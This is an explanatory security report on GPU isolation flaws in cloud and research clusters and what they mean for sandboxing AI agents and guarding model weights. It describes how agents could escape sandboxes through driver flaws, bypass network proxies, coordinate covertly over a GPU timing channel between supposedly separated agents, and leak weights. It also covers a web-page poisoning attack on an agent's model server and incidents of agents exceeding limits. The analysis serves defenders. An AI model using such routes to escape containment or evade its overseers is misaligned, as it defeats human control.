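This works only if each virtual machine holds a single tenant. Cloud companies often rent out virtual machines that customers use to run Kubernetes. If an AI service puts several of its own customers' containers in one of these, the virtual machine protects the cloud company but not the service's customers from one another.

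Wiz also warns that an attacker could use passwords and access keys on the host to reach the systems that control the whole service, and from there other customers' code and data. An operator therefore has to make sure that each virtual machine holds only the keys it needs for its own tenant.

A virtual machine is a much better barrier than a container alone, but it can fail too. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* reported a flaw that let a virtual machine read the host's memory in live sandboxes run by the web-hosting company Vercel. Researchers had run code on the host only in laboratory tests. In the NHN Cloud breach, an attacker reached a container and malicious code later appeared on some hypervisors, according to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*. NHN Cloud attributes the breach to the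 GPU driver, not the toolkit.

gVisor, the extra layer between a container and the host's kernel, gives less protection here than its reputation suggests. Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 could expose the host's files inside a gVisor container, probably because the toolkit does its work on the host, outside that layer. The final step to full control did not always work without changes, so gVisor made the attack harder on some systems. Ben Sasson and Riancho still recommend it, which is reasonable advice against many other container escapes but not a substitute for updating the toolkit.

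Operators can also restrict who may supply images. This would block the most direct route for all of these attacks, and it takes little effort for a company that builds its own software. It is much harder for a service that runs other people's containers, or for a sandbox in which an AI agent may build and start containers.

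## What is known about deployed systems

Researchers ran most of the experiments on machines they owned or had rented for testing. Records of real attacks and figures on how many tenants share GPUs would show how far the results apply to other machines. A few such records are public, but hardly any figures on sharing have been published.

### Official records of attacks on NVIDIA software

The American agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. Radical Notion, which compiles records of flaws, lists 127 in NVIDIA's "gpu driver". None of them is in CISA's catalogue, although 20 have public attack code. Radical Notion's list stops in 2021, so it doesn't cover the driver flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026.

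CISA also rates the exploitation of many new flaws as "none", "public proof of concept" or "active". Several NVIDIA flaws are rated "none", but CISA assigned those ratings too soon to have learned much about attacks. It rated CVE-2026-24190, the missing authorisation check in NVIDIA's driver, about an hour after the flaw's public record appeared (CIRCL), and it rated a flaw in the vGPU manager two days after that flaw's record appeared (GCVE, 2025).

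CISA's exploitation rating for NVIDIAScape, the container escape that Wiz demonstrated at Pwn2Own, is out of date by CISA's definitions. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), CISA entered "none" on 18 July 2025, less than nine hours after the record appeared. Wiz had published a working exploit the day before, and by mid-August the record linked to Wiz's post. CISA updated its part of the record in February 2026 but did not change the rating.

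CIRCL's record of CVE-2026-24190 includes a statistical forecast from June 2026 of about a 0.2% chance of an attack in the following 30 days. Such forecasts are based on detected attacks, so they are least reliable where attacks are hard to detect.

NHN Cloud's breach is the main public counterexample. The company blamed driver flaws but did not identify them, so outsiders cannot check whether CISA had rated any of them "none".

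### What monitoring tools can see

Edera's *GPU Runtime Security* explains why an operator might miss an attack on a GPU. Many security products monitor Linux machines through eBPF, which runs small programs in a restricted environment inside the operating-system kernel. These products can detect when a program opens a file or sends data over a network because those actions go through the kernel. When a program launches work on a GPU, only the request to the driver goes through the kernel. The products therefore can't observe what the GPU computes, which parts of its own memory it uses, its direct transfers to and from host memory, or traffic between GPUs over NVLink.

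NVIDIA's monitoring tool helps only a little, since it mostly reports general figures on request, such as how busy the GPU is. Edera sells isolation software, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem. It also describes NVIDIA's driver as closed, which is no longer true of the Linux kernel modules. Its main argument still holds, because open source code does not make the GPU's activity visible to the kernel.

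Timing attacks leave almost no trace, but driver attacks and container escapes usually change the host in ways that ordinary tools can detect, such as starting a new program as root. The lack of reported attacks is therefore almost worthless as evidence about timing attacks. It is somewhat better evidence about escapes, although these are reported only if the operator notices them and is willing to disclose them.

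### GPU flaws that attackers have used on phones

In June 2025, Qualcomm warned that three flaws affecting its Adreno GPUs, which are used in phones, "may be under limited, targeted exploitation". SecurityWeek (2025) reports that the warning relied on information from Google's Threat Analysis Group, and that the wording suggests commercial spyware. Neither Qualcomm nor Google described the attacks.

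Two of the flaws, CVE-2025-21479 and CVE-2025-21480, let a program run GPU commands without authorisation. The third, CVE-2025-27038, was a use-after-free involving Chrome's use of the Adreno driver (Security Boulevard's *Qualcomm Fixes Three Adreno GPU Flaws Abused in Android Attacks* (2025)). NVIDIA has repeatedly fixed the same kinds of mistake in its own drivers.

NIST's *CVE-2025-21479* (2025) confirms that the first flaw is in CISA's catalogue. CISA added the use-after-free on 3 June and, according to GCVE (2025), rated its exploitation "active". CISA set a deadline of 24 June for action. But the evidence is second-hand, and GCVE classes it as a vendor's report with 80% confidence.

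Arm has had a similar problem with its Mali GPUs. In June 2024, it said it was "aware of reports" that attackers had exploited CVE-2024-4610, a use-after-free in the Mali driver. SecurityWeek's *Arm Warns of Exploited Kernel Driver Vulnerability* notes that Arm had fixed the flaw two years earlier, so the attackers were presumably targeting devices that lacked the update. According to MITRE's *CVE-2024-4610* (2024), CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 12 June and rated it "active" the next day.

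A more recent case, CVE-2026-21385, may not strictly be a GPU flaw. The Hacker News (2026) places it in Qualcomm's graphics component, but the UAE Cyber Security Council lists it under the display driver. Google saw signs of limited attacks, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 3 March 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Qualcomm security advisory* (2026). The flaw's severity score was 7.8, the same as for CVE-2026-24190, but CISA knew of no attacks using CVE-2026-24190.

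These cases show that attackers will use flaws in GPU drivers when the target is worth the effort, but not how often this happens in data centres. Someone spying through a phone wants one person's messages, and nearly every app on the phone can reach the GPU driver. An attacker who wants data from a cloud company might find it easier to steal a password. Google's researchers also look for attacks on Android phones, whereas a cloud company may be the only one able to investigate its own servers.

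### What large clouds say about sharing

Sorensen's remark that AWS and Azure did not let different customers share a GPU still reasonably describes their large AI machines, but both companies also rent out parts of GPUs.

On AWS, ordinary G6 machines receive whole NVIDIA L4 GPUs by passthrough, according to *Amazon EC2 G6 Instances*. In July 2025, AWS introduced the G6f type, its first with a partitioned GPU. The smallest version has an eighth of an L4 and 3 gigabytes of GPU memory. *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025) suggests using G6f machines for remote workstations, game streaming and machine-learning research. That September, AWS added the same fractions to its application-streaming service and described them as "shared GPU capacity" in *Amazon AppStream 2.0 adds support for fractional GPU instances* (2025). Neither announcement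 specifies whether different customers can share a GPU. They probably can, because otherwise the rest of the GPU would sit idle when a customer rented only an eighth.

Azure has offered shares of an NVIDIA A10 since 2022, some as small as one-sixth of the GPU (InfoQ, 2022). NVIDIA confirms that each supported Azure machine type has either whole GPUs or part of one. In *Need full CUDA support (for vLLM, PyTorch, tensor ops, etc.)*, AG (2025) asked about a machine with part of a GPU, and a Microsoft moderator answered that the GPU was "likely shared among multiple VMs" and recommended the NC or ND series for a whole one. Jin and colleagues provide better evidence of sharing, because they detected other tenants' turns on the GPU from their own Azure machine.

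Microsoft promises each customer dedicated memory on a shared GPU. Its partitioning uses SR-IOV, a standard that lets one physical device appear as several, and *GPU Partitioning in Windows Server 2025 Hyper-V* (Thomas, 2025) describes the resulting isolation as enforced by hardware. This may well keep one customer from reading another's memory. But Jin and colleagues used the TLB to identify the websites a neighbour was visiting on the same card, the A10, so dedicated memory does not hide what a customer is doing.

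Lin and colleagues found no Rowhammer bit flips on the A10 or L4, which is more reassuring, though they tested only 1 of the 24 gigabytes on each card.

Customers can also divide a GPU themselves. Cast AI's *Fractional GPUs (AWS)* distinguishes AWS's ready-made fractions from time-slicing and MIG, which the customer sets up. Customers also set up the sharing on Google's Kubernetes service, which Lin and colleagues cite as an example of a time-shared cloud GPU. Each cluster there belongs to one Google customer, but that customer may be an AI service that runs many other people's code.

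### Smaller providers and research clusters

Smaller providers sometimes share GPUs more openly. Zhang and colleagues tested their covert channel on an A100 that Puzl Cloud shared in this way. The Next Web argues that companies selling GPU time by the hour have a financial reason to share cards, because giving each tenant a separate one costs more. It calls time-sharing "common in cloud AI services" but gives no figures.

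Some providers also control settings that their customers need for protection. Lin and colleagues rented A4000, A4500 and A5000 GPUs from a cloud company that had ECC off and offered no way to turn it on, so customers renting those GPUs could not follow NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer. This matters much more to a service that runs other people's programs than to someone who runs only trusted code on a whole card, for whom it matters little. Lin and colleagues notified the company, which they do not name, and report no response. One provider cannot represent the whole market, but other providers also have a reason to leave ECC off, because it takes up memory and reduces speed.

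Universities and research centres often let many people run their own code on the same machines, which is similar to the setup in several of the experiments. Research users, however, usually have accounts in their own names and can face consequences for misusing them. The centres' hardware is also more varied than that of a typical cloud product. EGI's *HIGH risk GPUBreach vulnerability* (2026) warned European centres that cards with GDDR6 memory were in common use for AI work.

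EGI named the L40S and the "RTX 6000 Pro" as problem cards without citing tests of either. The second name may refer to NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which uses GDDR7 memory rather than GDDR6. EGI also listed the A100, H100 and B200 as unaffected because they use HBM. That was too confident, since the published Rowhammer studies had not tested the H100 or B200.

### How operators responded to Rowhammer

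OSG (the Open Science Grid) acted on the Rowhammer findings twice in 2026. On 6 April, OSG (2026) rated GPUBreach as a high risk and told its members to avoid sharing GPUs between tenants. It also recommended ECC, up-to-date drivers, and limits on who could use the GPUs. OSG could not confirm that a patch was available, five months after the University of Toronto group told NVIDIA about the attack. The university's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that the team also found the driver flaw on other NVIDIA GPUs and driver versions.

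EGI passed on OSG's advice nine days later, but asked its members only to "consider taking action if appropriate". Six months earlier, it had threatened to suspend members that did not deal with Quarkslab's driver flaws. It could set a deadline for those flaws because NVIDIA had released an update, but members had no fix to install for faulty memory chips.

OSG issued its second advisory on 25 August, the day the embargo on GPUThor ended. It asked members to list their GPU models and memory types and to check that the IOMMU was restricting the GPU's access. It gave priority to shared machines, GDDR6 cards and systems on which users can run any GPU program. The last group probably includes much of a research network. Although the new attack was more powerful, the advice on sharing was weaker than in April, because it asked members only to "review" sharing. There is no public record of how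 many members followed either advisory.

Even when a flaw has a software fix, operators can be unsure whether they need to install it. In a post on NVIDIA's forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, the operator of servers at a financial company asked whether it had to install the May 2026 driver update. Its machines had no outside network connection, and the attack required local access. Dell had referred the operator to NVIDIA, but the operator had no paid NVIDIA support contract. Disconnecting a machine from outside networks makes it harder for an attacker to get in, but doesn't protect against a user or program already on it.

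### Time to a fix, and flaws without a CVE number

Software fixes usually arrived within months, while some hardware findings never led to a fix for existing cards.

| Finding | Reported to vendor | First response for users | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First container escape (CVE-2024-0132) | 1 September 2024 | Fix after 25 days | Fix incomplete; second one available by mid-February 2025 |
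| Quarkslab's driver flaws | 18 June 2025 | Fix after 113 days | Related code not fully changed |
| Two Adreno authorisation flaws | January 2025 | Fixes sent to phone makers in May 2025 | Each phone maker had to distribute them |
| CVE-2026-21385 (Qualcomm) | 18 December 2025 | Customers told after 46 days | Public in March 2026 |
| LeftoverLocals on AMD GPUs | September 2023 | First drivers with the fix in May 2024 | Protection off by default |
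| TLB leak under MIG | October 2022 | None reported | A30 and A100 still affected |
| GPUThor | 29 April 2026 | Guidance after 114 days | Full fix requires new hardware |

GPUThor may lack a CVE number because, as OSG's advisory points out, Rowhammer is a general weakness of memory chips, not one specific to NVIDIA. A CVE record normally names a product and its affected versions, and many scanners compare those versions with the software on a machine. For GPUBreach, EGI had to enter "N/A" for both the CVE number and the severity score.

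Official alerts can also omit such findings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), published five days after NVIDIA's notice about GPUThor, listed flaws in three other groups of NVIDIA products but did not mention the attack.

Some hardware findings receive CVE numbers, including LeftoverLocals and AMD's register leaks. Whether a finding gets one seems to depend largely on whether the vendor accepts that its product is at fault. NVIDIA did not treat the TLB attack on vGPU as a bug or the page-migration leak as a security issue. Yet a similar leak, the vGPU flaw in GCVE's record, received a number because it let one virtual machine see GPU statistics influenced by others. An operator who tracks only CVE numbers would learn about that flaw but could miss the timing attacks.

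### Measurements that would settle the question

Wiz's 37% estimate for NVIDIAScape does not measure how many cloud environments run different customers' code side by side. Measuring that would require cloud companies to publish, for each type of machine they rent, whether customers can share a GPU and what isolates the customers from each other. They would also need to publish the number of GPUs in each arrangement, their memory types, their ECC and IOMMU settings, and how many still run old drivers a month after a fix.

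Outside researchers could collect some of this information without attacking anyone. A customer can usually read a rented GPU's model and ECC setting, and Jin and colleagues' timing method can reveal whether other tenants are taking turns on it. Renting one machine of each type from a few dozen providers would show far more than is known now. AI companies and universities would have to survey their own private clusters.

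## What the findings mean for sandboxing AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, writing code or using websites. Operators usually run agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and other programs the agent can reach. The agent writes or downloads much of the code in the sandbox, and no person checks that code before it runs. The sandbox therefore has to withstand hostile code even if the operator trusts the agent.

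### Agents with and without access to a GPU

Almost every agent's model runs on a GPU, but usually on a server separate from the agent's sandbox. The sandbox sends text to the server and receives text back, and the server's operator decides which GPU programs process it. The memory, timing and driver attacks all require direct access to a GPU or its driver. An agent in this setup has no such access, so it would first have to break into the model server.

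Perot and Chen (2026) built a demonstration of this kind of system in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*. Three agents each ran in their own gVisor sandbox without a GPU. A model server in another sandbox had the machine's eight L4 GPUs, and the agents sent their requests to it. An attacker who took over an agent could have asked the server for text but could not have run a program on its GPUs.

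Some agents need to run their own GPU programs, for example to train a model or speed up GPU code. These agents can reach most of the flaws described so far. An agent whose sandbox has no GPU can also reach them if it can submit code to a GPU cluster, although any attack would then take place on the cluster's machines.

Such an agent could also run someone else's attack by accident. *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor* (Perot, 2023) notes that most models available online at the time used Pickle, a file format that can run arbitrary code when a program loads the file. An agent that downloads a model to improve it might run malicious code this way.

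Most sandbox products seem to be for agents that do not need a GPU. According to Northflank's *GPU sandboxes*, many of them run small virtual machines with a program called Firecracker, which cannot give those machines a GPU. Northflank sells sandboxes with GPUs, so it benefits from this comparison, but Google's product has a similar limit. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* can use either gVisor or small virtual machines, and only gVisor supports GPUs.

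### How gVisor handles GPU requests

gVisor's developers now promote it as gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*. When a program in a gVisor sandbox asks the operating system for something, a component called the sentry intercepts the request. The sentry is a substitute for most of the Linux kernel, and it runs as an ordinary process on the host. A program in the sandbox therefore has little direct contact with the real kernel.

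This does not work for a GPU, because only NVIDIA's driver can operate it. Instead, the sentry copies the program's request, along with any data the request refers to, sends its own version to the host's driver and copies the answer back. It can copy only the kinds of request that gVisor's developers have added support for, and it rejects the rest. This puts part of the driver out of an attacker's reach. But the sandbox must let through the requests that CUDA needs, so any flaw in how the driver handles those remains exposed.

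gVisor's 2023 design proposal, *Nvidia Driver Proxy*, lists extra isolation between GPU workloads "beyond that provided by the driver and hardware" as a non-goal. It also notes that NVIDIA disclosed driver flaws in batches every three or four months, with too little detail to tell how many of them filtering could stop. As of 2026, Google Cloud tells customers that gVisor "doesn't mitigate all NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities" but doesn't estimate what share it does mitigate.

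An attacker could also take over the sentry, so a Linux filter limits the requests it can send. However, the filter can check only a request's general type. The details of many NVIDIA requests are in a separate block of memory, which the filter cannot read. An attacker in control of the sentry could therefore send the driver some requests that the sentry would normally reject.

Once the driver has set up the work, the program communicates with the GPU mostly through shared memory, which gVisor does not inspect. Perot gives this as one reason gVisor hardly slows GPU work. The lack of inspection also means gVisor probably does nothing to stop Rowhammer or timing attacks, because these use ordinary GPU programs that the driver would accept like any other.

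Google Cloud tells customers not to use GPU time-sharing in sandboxed pods because the GPU does not fully isolate the pods from one another. This advice is more cautious than its general guide to GPU sharing, and it is better for agents because customers use sandboxes to run code they do not trust.

gVisor is still worth using with a GPU. An attacker in an ordinary container can look for a flaw anywhere in the Linux kernel or the GPU driver, while one in gVisor is mostly limited to the GPU driver and gVisor itself. But an operator who adds a GPU to a gVisor sandbox gives up some of the protection that was the reason for choosing gVisor.

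### NVIDIA's OpenShell and its claim about privileges

OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents in sandboxes. A component called the supervisor starts the agent as a user without administrator rights. The supervisor also uses two Linux kernel features: Landlock to limit which files the agent can open, and seccomp to block system calls that are useful for escaping a container. All network traffic has to go through a proxy, which refuses connections to any address the operator has not approved.

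A user can add a GPU to an OpenShell sandbox with a single option. NVIDIA calls this "GPU passthrough", but OpenShell's usual setup makes the host's GPU available inside a container rather than giving a whole GPU to a virtual machine. The agent's programs then use the host's GPU driver.

NVIDIA's *What is the best way to give a sandboxed agent GPU access*, a promotional page dated 18 March 2026, claims that an agent with a GPU "cannot escalate privileges through the GPU device". The driver's security record contradicts this. Five months earlier, Palmiotti and Lovejoy had presented an attack through NVIDIA's driver that let a program escape its container. In May, NVIDIA fixed a use-after-free in its Linux driver that might let an attacker gain higher privileges, and the drivers in use in March almost certainly contained that flaw.

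OpenShell's other restrictions might make a particular driver attack harder, since the attack could depend on a blocked system call. But the agent needs the GPU's device files to do its work, and the restrictions NVIDIA describes do not examine the requests it sends through those files. No one appears to have published a test of a driver attack from inside OpenShell.

NVIDIA makes a narrower claim elsewhere, that the GPU option only allocates hardware and leaves the sandbox's policy unchanged. This is true of the settings, but they provide less protection once the agent can send requests to a large, privileged driver.

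NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026) makes the related claim that Landlock and seccomp "cannot be bypassed through container escape techniques". They remain in force if a process only escapes its container. But the GPU driver runs in the same kernel that enforces them, so an attacker who takes control of the kernel through the driver can turn them off. Some escapes through the container toolkit also avoid them. In NVIDIAScape, the attacker's code ran in a host process before the container's software had started, so no Landlock rules for the agent could have applied to it.

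NVIDIA makes more cautious claims in its technical documentation than on its promotional pages. *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* recommends user namespaces for clusters without GPUs. This extra safeguard, which is off by default, makes a program that is root inside a container an unprivileged user on the host. NVIDIA has not verified that it works with its GPU software and tells operators to test it first. An operator who adds a GPU may therefore have to do without this layer of protection, even though NVIDIA promises on its promotional page that a GPU weakens none of the layers.

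OpenShell's introductory guide labels GPU support "experimental". The host must have NVIDIA's driver and the Container Toolkit, so flaws in either can affect the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Security Considerations*, the containers that install them on a Kubernetes machine need access to the host's files and permission to load kernel modules. The agent runs on a machine where GPU software has these privileges, although the agent itself does not receive them.

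OpenShell can also run each agent in a virtual machine with at most one GPU. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* recommends this for work that needs a stronger boundary than a container. But OpenShell never chooses a virtual machine automatically, so operators who keep the default settings get containers.

### The OpenShell and NemoClaw flaws of August 2026

On 25 August 2026, NVIDIA disclosed flaws in OpenShell and in NemoClaw, its software for running the OpenClaw agent inside OpenShell. The most serious allowed a sandbox escape. stack.watch's *NVIDIA OpenShell Linux Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) lists versions up to 0.0.33 as affected and rates the attack as easy, with severe effects beyond the sandbox. Those ratings give a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.9 out of 10. The cause was an ordinary software mistake, in which a program looked for a file in a place an attacker might control. The public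 description does not mention the GPU.

OSV's *CVE-2026-65091* (2026) describes another OpenShell flaw, scored 8.8, that let a malicious gateway run commands. The gateway creates and manages the sandboxes, so this attack comes from a component they trust.

The NemoClaw flaws were also conventional. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw InstaExec* (2026) describes an installer that could run untrusted code. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw OS Cmd Injection via Telegram Bridge (CVE-2026-65096)* (2026) describes a way to run commands through the component that connects an agent to Telegram.

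eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) covers a flaw in the link between the agent and its model. NemoClaw could start a local model server that accepted requests from other machines without a password. Researchers at Oasis Security showed that a malicious web page could reach the server and add instructions to the model, which then persisted across conversations. The attack changed the agent's behaviour without touching its sandbox. So an agent without a GPU can still be exposed through the server that runs its model, though the weakness here was a missing password check and not a failure of GPU isolation.

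### One training job under five arrangements

Suppose an agent has to train a small model. It writes the training program itself, and the job needs only part of a modern GPU. The table compares five ways to give the agent the compute it needs.

| Arrangement | Findings that apply | What the agent still shares with others | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No GPU in the sandbox | None directly, but those for the cluster apply if the agent can submit its own code to one | Host kernel or hypervisor, and any service that runs its jobs | Slow training on an ordinary processor, or the work of running a job service |
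| (b) Container with a GPU | Driver flaws, toolkit escapes and, on some cards, Rowhammer; leftover data and timing leaks if others use the GPU | Host kernel and GPU driver, and often the GPU | Almost no loss of speed, but prompt updates are essential |
| (c) gVisor with a GPU | The same as for a container, except driver flaws that gVisor's filter blocks | Host's GPU driver, and the GPU if the operator ignores Google's advice | Little loss of speed, but only CUDA programs and certain GPUs work |
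| (d) Virtual machine with a whole GPU | Driver flaws and Rowhammer, with effects that should stay inside the virtual machine; data left by the GPU's previous user; some timing leaks | Hypervisor, host memory and PCIe bus | A whole GPU, much of it idle |
| (e) Virtual machine with a MIG or vGPU share | Flaws in the vGPU manager, and leaks between tenants on the GPU | Everything in (d), plus the GPU and the vGPU manager | Part of a GPU, plus a supported card and NVIDIA's licensed software |

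The first option is the safest, but only if no GPU elsewhere runs the agent's code. An ordinary processor might be enough for training a very small model. Alternatively, the operator could write a fixed training program and let the agent choose only the data and settings. The agent would then get its trained model without running its own GPU program. The operator would still have to check that neither the data nor the settings could contain code. This arrangement would not suit an agent whose task is to invent new training methods.

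A sandbox without a GPU can also use a small virtual machine, which costs little compared with a GPU. Google Cloud puts the overhead at a quarter of a processor core and 130 mebibytes of memory per pod, with a start time of one to two seconds. A hundred such sandboxes would use 25 cores and about 13 gigabytes of memory beyond what the agents need. gVisor starts in less than a fifth of a second and uses less memory when idle, which helps an operator who starts thousands of short-lived sandboxes.

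An ordinary container is the easiest way to give an agent a GPU, but also the hardest to defend. Giving the agent its own GPU would protect its neighbours from most timing leaks, but not from a flaw in the driver they share. *GPU Security*, an undated analysis from the software company Golem Factory, says that a GPU user can reach the driver, the GPU's firmware and some of its hardware interfaces. It concludes that nobody outside the vendor could audit all of these effectively.

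Docker Sandboxes is a working example of giving a virtual machine a whole GPU. According to Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough*, the host's IOMMU must be on, and nothing else may be using the GPU. The feature is experimental and works only on Linux machines with x86 processors. Docker builds the sandbox's NVIDIA driver modules for each release, so users may have to wait for Docker before installing a driver fix, though the delay is less dangerous than it would be on a shared host.

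*GPU Security* finds one advantage for containers over passthrough. NVIDIA fully supports GPU use in containers, so a driver update can almost certainly fix any hole found there. Passthrough gives the agent more direct control of the hardware, where some flaws may have no fix. However, *GPU Security* also describes Docker's own isolation as much weaker. For an agent running untrusted code, passthrough's stronger protection of the host probably matters more than the easier fixes available with containers.

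A share of a GPU wastes less hardware than a whole one but takes more work to set up. Trifonov and Strumecki (2026), in *GPU Virtualization with VFIO, NVIDIA AI Enterprise, and AMD SR-IOV*, describe how their cloud company, CloudRift, uses passthrough for whole GPUs and MIG with NVIDIA's licensed vGPU software for fractions. They found no single method that worked on every GPU. Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* notes that operators can get the driver for the virtual machine only through NVIDIA's enterprise portal. Renting an AWS machine with an eighth of an L4 would avoid this work, and its 3 gigabytes of GPU memory might be enough for the job.

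An operator might put two agents in separate sandboxes to stop them from coordinating, for example when one checks the other's work. If both can run GPU programs on the same A30, even in separate MIG instances, the TLB channel could carry about 3,900 characters, or roughly a page of text, between them each second. The message would not pass through the network proxy. Both agents would have to cooperate, and one would have to know how to reach the other, but an operator who needs to keep them apart still should not put them on the same GPU.

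### How much GPU flaws matter for agents

Some security specialists consider GPU access a serious gap in containment. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* says that a container with a GPU gets "direct device file access to the GPU driver in the host kernel" and that NVIDIA puts performance before security. Edera sells an alternative, but several published attacks support its technical point.

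The case is stronger for agents than for most customers. The kernel that runs the GPU driver often enforces the limits on an agent's file and network access too, so a single driver flaw could remove them all. An agent can also keep trying to exploit such a flaw for as long as its operator lets it run, and it can read the source code of NVIDIA's open kernel modules.

The opposing view is that simpler failures do more harm. NVIDIA lists four common risks from agents: sending data to unauthorised places, stealing credentials, using services without permission and gaining higher privileges. Only the last would normally involve the GPU. An agent with a password and an approved connection can leak a company's source code without attacking the kernel. AI agents exceeded their intended limits in several publicised incidents in 2026, and the public accounts do not attribute any of them to a GPU flaw.

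OpenShell's default settings show how such failures can happen. The proxy blocks connections to addresses that the operator has not approved. But if the operator also sets rules for what the agent may do at an approved address, the proxy by default only logs violations and lets the requests through. NVIDIA advises operators to start this way and turn on blocking after checking that the rules are right. If an operator forgets to turn on blocking, the agent can keep breaking the rules. Similarly, if the host's kernel does not support Landlock, the sandbox issues a warning and starts without its file restrictions, unless the operator has set it to stop instead.

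The cloud security company Upwind similarly argued against overstating the risk from NVIDIAScape, because an attacker first had to be able to run a container on a machine with a GPU and the toolkit. That requirement is less reassuring when the potential attacker is an AI agent, since some operators let agents build and start containers.

The two sides are often talking about different agents. Most agents have no access to a GPU. For them the second view is clearly right, and an operator should spend the available time on networks, credentials and software updates. For an agent that runs its own GPU programs, those precautions still come first because they prevent the easiest attacks, but they cannot make up for the risk of a shared driver. How much that risk matters depends on what else is on the machine and on how likely the agent is to find or obtain a working driver attack, which nobody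 has measured publicly.

An agent with its own virtual machine may still get around the sandbox's network rules if they are enforced inside that machine. In OpenShell's virtual machine sandbox, according to NVIDIA, a supervisor inside the machine handles most of the control of network access. If an agent used a driver flaw to take over the machine's kernel, the host would remain safe, but the agent could probably bypass the supervisor and connect to addresses that the operator had never approved. It might also find any credentials that the supervisor held. An operator can guard against this by placing a firewall outside the virtual machine that allows only approved connections, and by giving the sandbox only credentials whose theft would do little harm.

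## What the findings mean for protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without paying for its training, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The owner can encrypt the weights on disk and when sending them over a network, but an ordinary GPU program cannot calculate with encrypted numbers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, IBM Research and Ohio State University, 2025) explains that code and data have to be readable in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them. A server that answers users around the clock therefore has readable weights in memory at all times.

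### What a thief could gain

Timing attacks are the least useful for stealing model weights. They give hints about which model a neighbour is running and how long its replies are, but do not reveal any weights.

Leftover data can include real weights, as in the LeftoverLocals experiment. Collecting a whole secret model this way would be hard, even with repeated reads, because the fragments aren't labeled with their position in the model and there is no public copy to compare them with. Local memory also tends to hold whatever a GPU program handled last, so the same fragments would probably keep coming back. Uncleared global memory would be much worse, because it could hold everything the previous program had loaded.

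An attacker who can read all of a GPU's memory can steal the model weights stored there. Lin and colleagues stole a language model's weights this way in GPUBreach, though only on a workstation card with error correction off. Driver attacks and container escapes are a more general threat because they don't depend on the type of memory. An attacker who becomes root on the host can usually copy the weights from its disk without attacking the GPU.

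The risk of theft also depends on the model's size. A model with 500 billion 16-bit weights takes up one terabyte and needs at least 13 H100s, so a thief who could read one of those GPUs would get about a thirteenth of the model. Such a model also wouldn't fit in a single MIG instance, so the leaks between instances mainly concern small models.

### How long the theft would take

The page-migration channel between MIG instances carried 8,500 bits per second. At that rate, sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) would take about 30 years, and correcting errors would add at least three more. The table compares this channel with others and with ordinary networks, ignoring errors.

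| Route | Speed per second | Time for one terabyte | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory shared by separate GPUs | 20 bits | 12,700 years | 13 seconds |
| Page migration between MIG instances | 8,500 bits | 30 years | 0.03 seconds |
| TLB between MIG instances | 31,000 bits | 8 years | 0.008 seconds |
| Cache of a linked P100 | 3.95 megabytes | 3 days | Under a millisecond |
| Leftover registers on an RTX 2070 | 241 megabits | 9 hours | Under a millisecond |
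| 1-gigabit network | 1 gigabit | 2.2 hours | Under a millisecond |
| 10-gigabit network | 10 gigabits | 13 minutes | Under a millisecond |

All these times assume that the thief already has a program that can read the weights and send them out, such as a trojan in the owner's software. Even with such a program, the slow channels are useless for stealing a large model. The linked-GPU and register channels are fast enough, but researchers measured them on a server GPU from 2016 and on a consumer card, not on current AI accelerators.

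Only the network limits how fast a thief with full memory access and an open connection can copy the weights, and the owner can make that limit much lower. If a data centre let only 10 gigabytes leave per day, a terabyte would take 100 days, which gives the owner time to notice. The GPU channels are too slow to get the weights around this defence in any useful time.

A slow channel can still leak a short secret, such as the key to an encrypted backup of the weights that a thief has already copied. Some techniques for building a model can also be described briefly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. At 8,500 bits per second, a thousand-word description of a training method would leak in about six seconds.

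### How GPU confidential computing works

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, present confidential computing as the way to protect data in use. Its purpose is to keep the weights secret even from someone who controls the host. The protection begins in the CPU, where Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts the memory of a "confidential" virtual machine. The hypervisor never has the key. Since the H100, NVIDIA has extended this protection to the GPU, in six steps:

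1. **Starting up.** The operator turns on confidential mode and resets the GPU, which loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. **Protecting memory.** The GPU turns most of its memory into a protected region. A firewall stops the host from reading that region or most of the GPU's control registers.
3. **Agreeing on keys.** The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
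4. **Attestation.** The GPU proves that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. NVIDIA builds a unique secret key into every GPU at the factory. Using a second key derived from it, the GPU signs a report with measurements of its firmware and settings. Software in the virtual machine checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificates and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
5. **Moving the weights.** The virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts them in a part of the host's memory that both sides can reach, called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies them, checks that nobody has changed them and decrypts them inside the protected region.
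6. **Cleaning up.** Before another user gets the GPU, it destroys the keys and wipes its memory.

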